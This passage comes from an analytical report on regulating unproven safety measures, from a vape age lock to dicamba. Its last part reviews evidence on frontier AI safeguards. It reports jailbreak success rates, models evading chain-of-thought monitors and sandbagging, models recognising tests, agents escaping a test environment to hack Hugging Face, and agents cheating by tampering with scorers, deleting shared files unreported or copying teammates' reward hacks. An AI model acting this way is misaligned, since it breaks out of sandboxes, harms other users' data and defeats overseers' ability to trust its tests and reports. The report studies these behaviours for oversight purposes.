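There is some evidence that sales restrictions help. Youth vaping declined from its 2019 peak as enforcement increased, and *After the FDA spent years rejecting over flavored vape products* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that credits a crackdown on sales to minors, together with a public education campaign, with keeping almost 450,000 young people from smoking. The FDA claimed only that sales restrictions do not reduce the risk enough to excuse a maker from showing that its flavour has an added benefit. That was a reasonable conclusion, since as many as 2.55 million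 young people were still vaping in 2022.

A regulator can fairly presume that a measure will fail if it works in the same way as measures that have already failed, but it has much less reason to do so if the measure merely has a similar name. "Age verification", for example, could mean a website that asks for a date of birth or a device that won't switch on without its registered owner. These have little in common except the name, and a presumption against both would have ruled out the lock that the FDA later accepted.

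The regulator also has to read each plan, at least far enough to see whether it contains anything new. The FDA failed to do this in 2021. Triton and Vapetasia probably lost nothing, since their measures were familiar, but the agency would have treated a company with a better idea the same way. A quick check for unfamiliar measures would have avoided years of litigation over this point.

Companies also need to know about the presumption before they apply. The FDA called marketing plans critical but warned that the usual measures would not be enough. A company that relied on the first statement might have spent money on its plan that it needed for a trial. After the NicQuid ruling, the FDA may also be legally required to publish such a presumption for comment. That case was about the comparison with tobacco flavours, but the same argument could apply to any presumption that its staff must follow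 in every case.

### The lock on the Glas device

On 5 May 2026, the FDA authorised mango, blueberry and two menthol pods from Glas, a company in Los Angeles. To use them, a customer downloads an app, proves with government identification that they are at least 21, and pairs the device with their phone. The app runs random biometric checks to confirm that the registered person is using the device, according to the FDA announcement. The device also rejects counterfeit pods, and users can't refill the genuine ones.

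The phone has to stay within about 10 metres of the device. According to the announcement, the device will not work away from the phone, but the FDA's *Director's Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026) describes a grace period of an hour before it locks. That seems to give a teenager up to an hour with a borrowed device. Even so, the lock keeps checking after the sale, which no shop can do.

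Glas tested the lock on 43 people under 21, none of whom could activate the device. Among 120 adults over 21, between 83% and 96% completed the verification, so the lock will also block some adult smokers who might have switched to e-cigarettes.

Glas had also run the kind of study the FDA normally requires for flavours. For three months, it followed adults who smoked more than ten cigarettes a day, were open to trying e-cigarettes and had no plans to quit. Depending on the flavour, 12% to 18% switched completely, and nearly half of the users cut their smoking by at least half. The FDA compared this with published studies in which fewer than 6% of smokers quit with little or no help. The comparison favours Glas because those studies measured quitting after six to twelve months, by which time some of Glas's switchers may have gone back to cigarettes.

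The mango, blueberry and menthol pods did not help smokers significantly more than the tobacco-flavoured one. Under its usual approach, the FDA would have refused them. The agency instead reasoned that the benefit a maker must show depends on the size of the risk. If a lock reduces young people's use of a mango pod to about the level expected for a tobacco-flavoured pod, the mango pod doesn't have to help smokers more.

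This reasoning is sound, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on the lock. If the lock fails in everyday use, young people can use a fruit flavour that appeals to them, while smokers get no demonstrated advantage over Glas's own tobacco pod. A study that finds no significant difference can miss a small one, and some smokers may refuse to try anything that tastes of tobacco, but Glas demonstrated neither effect.

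The FDA estimated that Glas's flavoured pods would cause about 286 to 2,000 cancers per 100,000 lifetime users, compared with 10,000 for cigarettes and a median of 264 for the e-cigarettes it had already authorised. Switching to Glas would therefore greatly reduce a smoker's cancer risk, but using it may slightly increase the risk for someone who would otherwise have used a typical authorised e-cigarette.

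### Conditions, doubts and alleged political pressure

The FDA acknowledged that its evidence on the lock was limited because the test included few people under 21 and took place in controlled conditions. It accepted that "there may be some residual risk to youth" because nobody knew how the lock would perform in real use.

The FDA therefore attached conditions to the authorisation. Glas must aim its advertising at people aged 21 and over, report who sees it, and follow further restrictions on promotion and sales. It must also measure how well its youth protections work and send the results to the FDA. The agency can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if, for example, there is a "notable increase" in young people's use of the products, but it did not say how large an increase that would be.

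The FDA considers advertising and sales conditions like these too weak to offset the appeal of flavours. They may usefully supplement a working age lock but can't substitute for it. The duty to measure the lock's performance is more valuable, because it could provide the real-world evidence the FDA lacked when it made its decision.

Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that President Trump pressed the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, to allow the products and rebuked him for moving too slowly. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, responded that "Gold Standard Science" was the only factor guiding the administration's health policy, and that the previous administration had cracked down on flavoured products despite evidence that they help adults quit. Glas's study partly supports the claim about quitting. Its pods seemed to help smokers switch, but the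 flavours did not measurably add to the effect.

If the report is accurate, the FDA's confidence in the lock is weaker evidence that the lock works, so the test results matter more. The lock may still be effective even if the report is accurate.

The authorisation came while the FDA was reconsidering its overall approach to flavours. FDA's *Open Public Comment Period* (2026) describes the agency's March 2026 draft guidance on how much added benefit a flavoured product must show. The agency still regarded fruit and sweet flavours as riskier than tobacco flavour, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Flavored ENDS PMTAs* (2026). In a letter dated the same day as the Glas decision, Senators Collins and Durbin (2026) warned Makary that the guidance could endanger children's health by leading to more flavoured products.

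### What a test on 43 people can show

Nobody under 21 got past the lock in the test, but that only rules out high failure rates, as with a test that finds no leaks of personal data from an AI model. If each person under 21 has the same chance *p* of activating the device, independently of the others, the test rules out with 95% confidence only values of *p* above roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested, or about 7% for 43 people.

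| People under 21 tested, with none getting in | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Number who could get in, per 10,000 who try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43 | 6.7% | 670 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| About 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A small test can easily miss an uncommon failure. If 1 in 100 people under 21 could open the lock, a test on 43 people would still record no failures about 65% of the time.

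The 7% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Even a lock that let in 7% of the under-21s who tried it might well be good enough for the FDA. If sampling error were the only problem, the test would be fairly reassuring.

The bigger problem is that *p* doesn't stay the same. A teenager who finds a way round the lock can post a video of it, and everyone who watches then has a much better chance than the people in the test. Suppose 15% of the under-21s who want to use the device learn a trick that works 80% of the time. Then 12% of them get in, even if the lock stops everyone else. A larger test would not reveal this, because 3,000 people who didn't know the trick would also fail. People can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 30 attempts would give a 26% chance of getting in.

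The simplest way round the lock may be to get help from an older friend, who could register the device, leave the phone in the same room and pass the occasional biometric check before handing the device back. The random checks make this inconvenient, but the FDA's summary does not mention a test in which an adult helped.

A more informative test would recruit teenagers who wanted to get past the age lock, give them several weeks to share ideas, and pay those who succeeded. It would not produce a reliable failure rate for the whole population, but it could show whether an easy method exists. Glas would have to repeat the test after launch, since people will keep looking for new methods.

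The FDA's earlier presumption against marketing plans has a similar limit. No plan the agency had read had worked well enough, just as no one in the Glas test had opened the lock. Both records are good evidence of how similar attempts will turn out, but weak evidence about new approaches.

### What refusal by default achieved

The default did get some companies to produce evidence. Before the Glas case, NJOY and Juul had won authorisation for menthol e-cigarettes by showing that the menthol products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. Glas paid for a randomised study as well as a test of its age lock.

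It is less clear whether a good lock would be enough without such a study. Shortly after the Glas decision, the FDA told the court in the VDX case that the authorisations showed it was judging each product individually. VDX responded that the agency was still checking mechanically for a comparative study, and that Glas had submitted one, though its results showed no advantage. In the NicQuid case, the Fifth Circuit treated the Glas decision as genuinely individual. Still, nobody will know for certain until a company applies with a well-tested lock and no comparative study. If VDX is right, small companies that can't afford a trial have little reason to develop a lock.

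Refusal also protects young people only if the refused products leave the shops. After the Glas decision, the FDA counted just 45 e-cigarette products that Americans could lawfully buy, but many others were still on sale illegally. The government has since adopted or kept a policy that lets some vape products onto the market without full FDA approval. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured liquid, has asked to defend that policy in court because reversing it could force its products off the shelves. A teenager who can't unlock a Glas device may therefore still find a fruit-flavoured one for sale that has no lock.

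## What the cases share and where they differ

The FDA refused flavoured e-cigarettes by default, and a few of their makers gave it better evidence than it got from the drug companies whose safety programmes it kept running. The table compares all seven cases.

| Case | Mitigation | Missing evidence | Who had to prove what | Response | Did better evidence follow? | What happened to the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
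| US drug safety programmes | Training, registries, checks before dispensing | Whether they changed prescribing or reduced harm | Companies had to report, but weak reports rarely cost them anything | Left in place, with repeated requests | Little from companies; more from the FDA's own clozapine studies | Clozapine stayed on sale and its programme ended |
| Dicamba | Spraying rules on the label | Whether they protect neighbours' plants | Makers had to satisfy the EPA, which had to defend its approvals in court | Four time-limited approvals | Some, mainly from damage reports and stricter state rules | Approved until February 2028 |
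| Chemical workers | Respirators and gloves | How many workers wear them properly | The EPA, according to the Fifth Circuit | Full credit, later none | No | Methylene chloride stays in use without the 2024 limits |
| TikTok | Contracts, access controls, storage outside China | Whether Chinese law reaches data opened in China | The company | Fines and a suspension order | Much legal opinion, mostly about servers | Transfers continue |
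| Chromium trioxide | Ventilation, respirators and similar measures | Exposure at most sites | The applicants | Approval with conditions, which a court annulled | Some, in narrower applications | Covered users could continue |
| Hydroxyethyl starch | Limits on which patients may have it | Whether doctors obey the limits | Companies had to supply the studies | Tighter rules, then suspension | Yes, twice | Suspended, but not in Germany or Poland |
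| Flavoured e-cigarettes | Sales limits, later an age lock | Whether they keep minors away | The maker | Refusal by default | Yes, from a few makers | A few authorised, many sold illegally |

None of these regulators had a good study of the mitigation in real use when it first had to decide. The cases differed mainly in what the company stood to lose if no study ever appeared.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

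A company that investigates the harm it causes pays for the research and may face new restrictions or a lawsuit because of what it finds. In *Commons Ignorance*, a law review article on missing environmental data, Wagner (2004) argues that American law adds to this disincentive by punishing companies more severely when they know about their pollution. Factory managers who notice a pungent smell in their emissions and don't investigate will probably face only civil penalties, while those who measure the emissions, find too much pollution and do nothing risk criminal prosecution.

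Companies do volunteer unfavourable information when disclosure costs them little. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, and by January 2002 about 1,500 organisations had reported violations at 6,065 facilities. But more than 83% of the settlements involved two laws with clear reporting duties. These violations, such as missing paperwork, cost little to fix, and inspectors could easily have found them. Wagner suspects that companies keep quiet about violations that are expensive to correct and hard to detect.

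Drug companies had a similar reason to count the doctors they had trained instead of checking how those doctors prescribed.

### Rules that make silence expensive

The usual remedy is an information-forcing rule, which makes the party holding the information worse off if it stays silent. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) traces the idea to the contract law scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Their main example is a nineteenth-century English case in which a miller sued a shipper for delivering a crankshaft late. The mill had stood idle, but the court refused to award the lost profits because the shipper had not known how much depended on the delivery. Under that rule, a miller with a lot at stake has to tell the shipper beforehand or bear the loss.

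The law sets a harsh rule that a company can escape only by producing information or an acceptable alternative. Ayres and Gertner called this a "penalty default", and Karkkainen applies the idea to regulation.

His best example is Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986. Businesses must warn anyone they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For cancer, the limit is one extra case per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. A factory can hardly be sure that its warning has reached everyone downwind, so it remains open to lawsuits unless its emissions stay below a numerical limit set by the state. Industry therefore had a reason to help the state set limits, and the state published 282 in less than five years. Under most other laws, companies gain from delaying such limits.

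It is less certain that Proposition 65 reduced pollution. California's emissions of carcinogens into the air reportedly fell by 85% between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. But that comparison comes from David Roe, who co-wrote the law, and other rules and public reporting schemes also pressured polluters during that time.

Some invented numbers show how much the default matters. Suppose a company's permission to sell a product is worth $100 million, a proper study of its safety measure costs $5 million, and a bad result would end that permission. The company thinks the study has an 80% chance of going well.

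If the company can keep its permission without a study, commissioning one costs it $5 million plus a 20% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $25 million. If the regulator requires a study before granting permission, the same study has an expected gain of $75 million, and it would be worth paying for at any chance of success above 5%.

The default also affects what a regulator can infer when a company submits no evidence. When permission continues regardless, even a confident company has no reason to test its measure, so the regulator can infer little from the lack of a study about whether the measure works. When permission requires evidence, a large company that still runs no study probably doubts its measure, but a small company may be unable to afford one. If its permission is worth only $4 million, the $5 million study would cost more than it could earn back, however good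 the measure is.

### Which responses produced evidence

The e-cigarette case fits the theory best, because makers could not sell legally without evidence and a few of them produced it. Most did not, and many products that regulators refused to authorize stayed on sale, which reduced the penalty for not supplying evidence.

The hydroxyethyl starch case shows that a regulator can also get evidence from a company that already has permission to sell its product. The European regulators made studies a condition of keeping that permission, and in 2018 they specified what the next study had to measure and when it was due. The resulting study was the most useful effectiveness study in any of the seven cases.

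A burden of proof has little effect unless the regulator enforces it. For chromium trioxide, it began to matter only after the Court annulled the approval and the Commission asked 12 other applicants for the missing information.

TikTok also bore the burden of proof, and it responded with a great deal of material on the wrong question. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that information-forcing rules tend to produce too much of the wrong kind of information. The fentanyl makers' surveys of what doctors knew are another example.

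This objection is a good reason for regulators to specify what evidence companies must produce, but not to stop requiring it. Wagner would have regulators prescribe the test in detail wherever they can, so that a company has little room to shape the result. Where the company knows too much more than the regulator for that to work, she would have the regulator assume the worst about the harm and relax the rules only when the company produces credible evidence that the harm is smaller. She would also require researchers to disclose how much control the sponsor had over a study.

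Some of the best evidence came from sources other than these two methods. The FDA learned about clozapine from hospital, insurance and veterans' records, and the EPA learned about dicamba from states with stricter rules than their neighbours. A regulator can gather such evidence without the company's cooperation, but only if someone else has kept usable records or tried a different rule.

### Which responses produced new promises

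In the dicamba case, regulators responded to each failure mainly with a new set of restrictions. European regulators did the same with hydroxyethyl starch in 2018, though they also ordered another study. TikTok kept adding to its protections while the Irish regulator was judging the earlier ones.

Karkkainen describes how the National Environmental Policy Act encourages US federal agencies to rely on mitigations. The act requires an agency to write a long environmental impact statement before any project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency can avoid the statement by adding mitigations that are supposed to bring the damage below "significant". Agencies made about 50,000 findings of no significant impact a year, and he thinks a large fraction probably relied on mitigations.

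This may have improved many projects at the planning stage. But the law did not clearly require agencies to carry out the mitigations, and agencies did not usually check whether they worked. An agency that said nothing faced a real penalty, but it could avoid the penalty by promising mitigations. Karkkainen proposes monitoring each project afterwards and adjusting the mitigations if they fall short.

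The 2026 dicamba approval goes part of the way towards this. The American Soybean Association (2026) attached Bayer's approval notice to a lawsuit challenging some of the restrictions as arbitrary. Under the notice, Bayer must send the EPA every damage report it receives, even if it believes the farmer misused the product. Each report must include the location, the weather and the distance from the sprayed field, if Bayer has that information. Bayer can lose the approval if it breaks these terms.

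The notice requires less evidence for new mitigations. Bayer can add another volatility-reducing agent to its approved list after a laboratory test in plastic containers, with as few as three repetitions at each of three temperatures. The test measures dicamba in the air for 24 hours, although dicamba can keep evaporating from a field for several days. The test can't show whether an additive protects a neighbour's crop, though it may be a fair way to compare two additives.

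### Which responses produced delay

The FDA's open-ended requests led to the clearest delay, because nothing happened when a company sent another poor assessment. Fixed deadlines can prevent such delays, but only if missing one hurts someone who can supply the evidence.

In 1984, Congress was frustrated that the EPA had written so few rules on hazardous waste. It set dates on which dumping various kinds of waste on land would become illegal unless the EPA had issued treatment standards by then. According to Karkkainen, the agency had done very little over the previous decade but met the deadline for every category. The waste industry had a strong reason to supply data and not obstruct the standards, because the alternative was a ban.

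The deadline for chromium trioxide had the opposite effect, because the companies lost nothing when the Commission missed it.

Dicamba's approval expires unless the EPA renews it, which puts the pressure on the manufacturers. The National Agricultural Law Center, which tracks farm law, reports that the EPA first proposed an approval lasting at least fifteen years, so the final two-year term was a large change. But the timetable weakens this pressure, because Bayer had to apply for renewal by 6 August 2026, before the first growing season ended and before the most relevant evidence existed. Bayer's first annual damage report is due on 15 January 2027, and the EPA can still use it because the agency has until February 2028 to decide.

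Courts can also run out of time to rule on short approvals. The National Family Farm Coalition recounts that judges had already heard arguments about the 2016 dicamba approval when the EPA issued an amended one, so they dismissed the case without a decision but ordered that the next challenge move faster. The National Agricultural Law Center warns that the current approval could also expire before the court rules on it.

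### What seems to explain the regulators' choices

Four circumstances might explain why some regulators were stricter than others.

| Case | Already in use? | Did users have a substitute? | Could the regulator demand studies? | What did the courts do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clozapine | Yes | No, for many patients | It could ask, with little power to enforce | Nothing |
| Dicamba | Yes | Few, for resistant weeds | Yes, as a term of approval | Struck down two approvals |
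| Methylene chloride | Yes | Depends on the use | Yes, by ordering tests | Struck down the restrictions |
| TikTok | Yes | The company could move the work, at a cost | Yes, the company had to show protection | Upheld the breach, cancelled the suspension order |
| Chromium trioxide | Yes | Disputed | Yes, before approval | Annulled most of the approval |
| Hydroxyethyl starch | Yes | Yes, for most patients | Yes, as a condition of the licence | The suspension still stood in 2023 |
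| Flavoured e-cigarettes | Yes, mostly illegally | Yes, tobacco-flavoured ones | Yes, before authorisation | Mostly upheld the FDA |

Every product was already in use in some form, which helps explain why stopping one was so hard, but not why the cases differed. When the EPA publicly defended its 2026 dicamba decision, it acknowledged that earlier use had caused damage, but stressed that farmers said they needed the product and that other dicamba herbicides were already on the market.

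Of the differences between the cases, the availability of substitutes most closely matches how strict regulators were. They were strictest about hydroxyethyl starch, which doctors could usually replace with saline or a similar fluid, and about fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which smokers could replace with tobacco-flavoured ones. They were most patient with clozapine and dicamba, whose users had few other options. This difference is partly justified, because withdrawing a product does more harm when nothing can replace it. But a regulator can accept a claim of necessity too easily, as the Commission did when it failed to establish that chromium trioxide had no suitable alternatives.

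The power to demand studies had more effect on how much a regulator knew than on how strict it was, but the regulator had to use that power. The EPA, for example, could order tests on industrial chemicals but still had no good figures on respirator use.

Courts struck down lenient decisions on dicamba and chromium trioxide, but also the strict limits on methylene chloride and the order suspending TikTok's data transfers. In several of these cases, the judges objected that the regulator had assumed something about the mitigation without enough evidence. But a court can only remove a bad decision, and the EPA approved dicamba again four months after losing in court in 2020.

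### Trade secrets

Companies sometimes have good reasons to hide evidence from competitors, who might copy a formula or benefit from an expensive study without paying for it. The older regimes therefore usually limit what the public can see but still require the company to show the evidence to the regulator.

In US pesticide law, for example, Bayer may mark parts of its annual report on weed resistance as confidential under the dicamba notice, but it must still send the EPA the whole report, including its sales in each state. The notice also makes it much harder for Bayer to hide a trial that went badly, because the company must list all its dicamba studies, explain why it stopped any it abandoned, and name at least two people for each study who may "freely discuss with EPA all aspects of their dicamba research".

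Pesticide law also lets a company recover some of the money it spends on research without keeping the results secret. According to Wagner, a manufacturer that benefits from a competitor's earlier data may have to pay part of the cost of producing them.

For industrial chemicals, Wagner found in 2004 that Congress had excluded most health and safety data from trade secret protection, but that companies could easily get round this by stamping a document "confidential". The EPA generally accepted the claim until someone formally requested the document. Companies faced no penalty for claiming too much, while officials faced significant penalties for wrongly releasing a secret. In 1990, the EPA challenged over 700 claims on its own initiative and seems to have made real progress against excessive ones. Wagner's account predates the 2016 changes to the chemicals law, so it is a better guide to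 the problem than to the current rules.

The stamp kept these documents from the public but not from the EPA, which is the normal arrangement. But Wagner warns that in many instances companies can restrict even the EPA's access, and the protections she discusses include sealed court settlements and nondisclosure contracts. Similarly, the dicamba notice requires Bayer to hand over documents from lawsuits about crop damage, except those that are legally privileged or under a court's protective order.

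In the two medicines cases, secrecy was not the main obstacle. The FDA lacked evidence because companies had not collected the right data or had left them out of their assessments. European regulators received the full study of hydroxyethyl starch, and the European Medicines Agency published an assessment with results for each country, so outsiders could check its committee's reasoning.

Access also doesn't help if the regulator never looks, as with the TikTok data stored on Chinese servers.

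When evidence is kept from the public, outsiders can't check how the regulator used it, even if the regulator saw everything. The Center for Biological Diversity and another group had to sue for the records showing that the EPA had let Bayer choose between stricter and looser dicamba rules.

### What seven cases cannot show

These seven cases were chosen because they are well documented, and most of the documents exist because something went wrong. Courts, auditors and campaign groups write at length about failures and disputes. A regulator that asked for a good study and got one would leave far fewer documents. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often mitigations fall short, how often regulators give way and how much courts matter.

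Seven cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. Four yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 16 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Even if the seven had been picked at random and had all followed the same pattern, the pattern could still fail in about a third of similar cases. If it held in only 65% of cases, seven random picks would all follow it about 5% of the time.

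The cases are also not independent. The FDA and the EPA each account for two of them, and the European Commission made the main decision in two more, so one agency's habit could easily look like a general rule. Several cases are unfinished, and a new ruling on dicamba or TikTok could change how they look.

Comparisons within one agency or one product are somewhat more convincing, because fewer other factors differ. But even the contrast between the FDA's drug and e-cigarette cases has more than one possible explanation. Drug companies were defending medicines that some patients could not replace, while e-cigarette makers wanted permission for flavours that smokers could do without.

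## What is known about whether frontier AI safeguards work

Developers of frontier AI test their safeguards heavily, and the results have been improving, but there is very little evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevent in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review begun at the request of governments, concluded in its second update that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The latest full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves afterwards, and developers often keep key information to themselves.

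### What developers measure

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and then count how often it refuses. They also count how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Testers then try jailbreaks, inputs designed to bypass the model's safety training.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found earlier, and trained it to refuse more when a user has been flagged as a possible high risk. The overview summarises a longer system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Its comparison with Sol doesn't show how much risk remains. A large improvement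 can still leave serious risk, as it did when violations of the rules on hydroxyethyl starch fell a great deal but thousands of patients were still in danger.

Outside testers provide some absolute figures. The security company Gray Swan maintains the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with a biological weapon. For three models from November 2026, it was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%, respectively. A successful jailbreak is still far from an attack, since the model's answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook.

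The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes progress. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's request, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if they detect something dangerous. Developers can test a filter on sample conversations, but measuring how well it works in real use is much harder because they can't count the dangerous exchanges it missed.

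Suppose a filter receives 1,000 dangerous requests and 100 million harmless ones in a day, catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It stops 950 dangerous requests, misses 50 and flags 100,000 harmless ones. Staff who reviewed the flagged requests would find that fewer than 1 in 100 were dangerous, and they would not see the 50 the filter missed. These numbers are invented. To get real ones, a developer would have to search the traffic its filter passed as safe.

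Developers can also limit who gets a model's most dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow for defensive work. A company can count the users it has approved more easily than it can tell whether any of them misuse the model, or whether the people it turned away found another one. Developers can't limit access to a model once they have let anyone download its files.

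Monitoring means checking what a model does while people use it. One method is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever outside customers use it to operate other software. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

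That result is encouraging, but flags count only the misbehaviour a monitor detects. OpenAI also found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. A fall in flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, better concealment or both. OpenAI thinks Astra does behave better, and notes that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was told to evade.

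The last safeguard is security for the model's files. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters, access limits and monitoring. OpenAI reports that it encrypts checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, and isolates models like Astra more strictly inside the company. Its overview gives no measure of how well this would hold up against a skilled intruder. OpenAI has good reason to withhold details that would help a thief, but outsiders are left with the company's word. The absence of a known theft is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and may go unnoticed.

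### Whether harm falls

Developers publish a lot about how their safeguards perform in tests, which helps to predict whether harm falls but can't replace measuring it.

For the worst harms, it may be impossible to observe directly whether safeguards work. Suppose that, without safeguards, AI would help someone carry out a major biological attack once every 20 years on average. Even if the safeguards did nothing, there would be about a 78% chance of no such attack in a given five-year period, so five years without one would give a regulator very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

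Data on more common harms are poor, although these harms should be easier to count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A language model sorted the complaints and nobody verified them. The collection also can't show how often agents cause problems, because it doesn't record how many tasks they completed without trouble or how many users never complained. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report unprompted.

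An accident in July 2026 was more informative. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI later tested its safeguards and concluded that those in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

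If OpenAI is right, those safeguards did not help because they were not fully in place where the accident happened, and no test of a finished product would have revealed that gap. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers to do evaluations inside companies, but the accident supports it.

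### Why a good test result may not carry over

People who want to misuse an AI model look for new ways to do it, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same even when doctors ignore the label. Gray Swan runs public contests in which participants try to break models' safeguards. It counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. About a quarter of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each, so skill or persistence seems to matter a great deal.

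Even an unskilled attacker can improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, as in the biological test of GPT-6.2 Astra, 24 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a person may learn from failure, which raises the chance, or the developer may notice and close the account, which ends the attempts. A jailbreak rate for the model alone therefore can't show how well the whole service is protected. A test with no successes can't rule out a method that nobody has found yet, which was also a weakness of the trial of the Glas age lock.

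Models also change faster than anyone can study them in use. European regulators gave the makers of hydroxyethyl starch 24 months to report on whether doctors followed the rules, and the drug did not change in that time. Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are dated 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A two-year study of either model would mostly describe a product that customers had stopped using.

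Developers can rerun old tests on a new model in much less time, which is probably the best available answer to the problem. But a new model can be safer in one way and less safe in another. For example, GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor.

A third difficulty, which has no close parallel in the older cases, is that some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. In November, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of such awareness than before. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is, and a larger test of the same kind won't correct the error.

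Nobody has shown how much the published figures are distorted by models noticing that they are being tested. A model that mentions a test might have behaved just as well without noticing it. Still, six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The FDA made a similar distinction when it accepted the Glas lock but asked for evidence from real use.

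### How often agents cheat in outside tests

InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan's tracker is useful partly because an outside firm runs the same tests on models from competing companies and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

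| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These December 2026 figures measure how the models behave, but not whether a particular safeguard works. Several developers have models that rarely cheat, so heavy cheating is avoidable. The rates for Google's three models range from 8% to almost 63%, so a regulator can't judge a model by who made it.

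The low scores should be read with caution because twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work that agents do, and a model may recognise some of them as tests. Other testers have found more cheating, though on different tasks and older models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report what they had done. Those tests involved five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

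Testing agents one at a time may also overstate how safe they are, because companies increasingly use them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

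Of the agents that saw an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work: 70% of agents that had seen one cheated on a fresh problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions. The experiments used tasks that agents could pass by fooling an automatic check, so the rates would probably be lower where cheating is harder. But a safeguard that looks adequate for one agent may fail with a hundred agents that can read each other's work.

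### Who may see the developers' evidence

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about safeguards internally, in training records, monitoring logs and unpublished test results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors see some of it. Each company chose its own assessors and negotiated the terms with them.

| Assessor and developer | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
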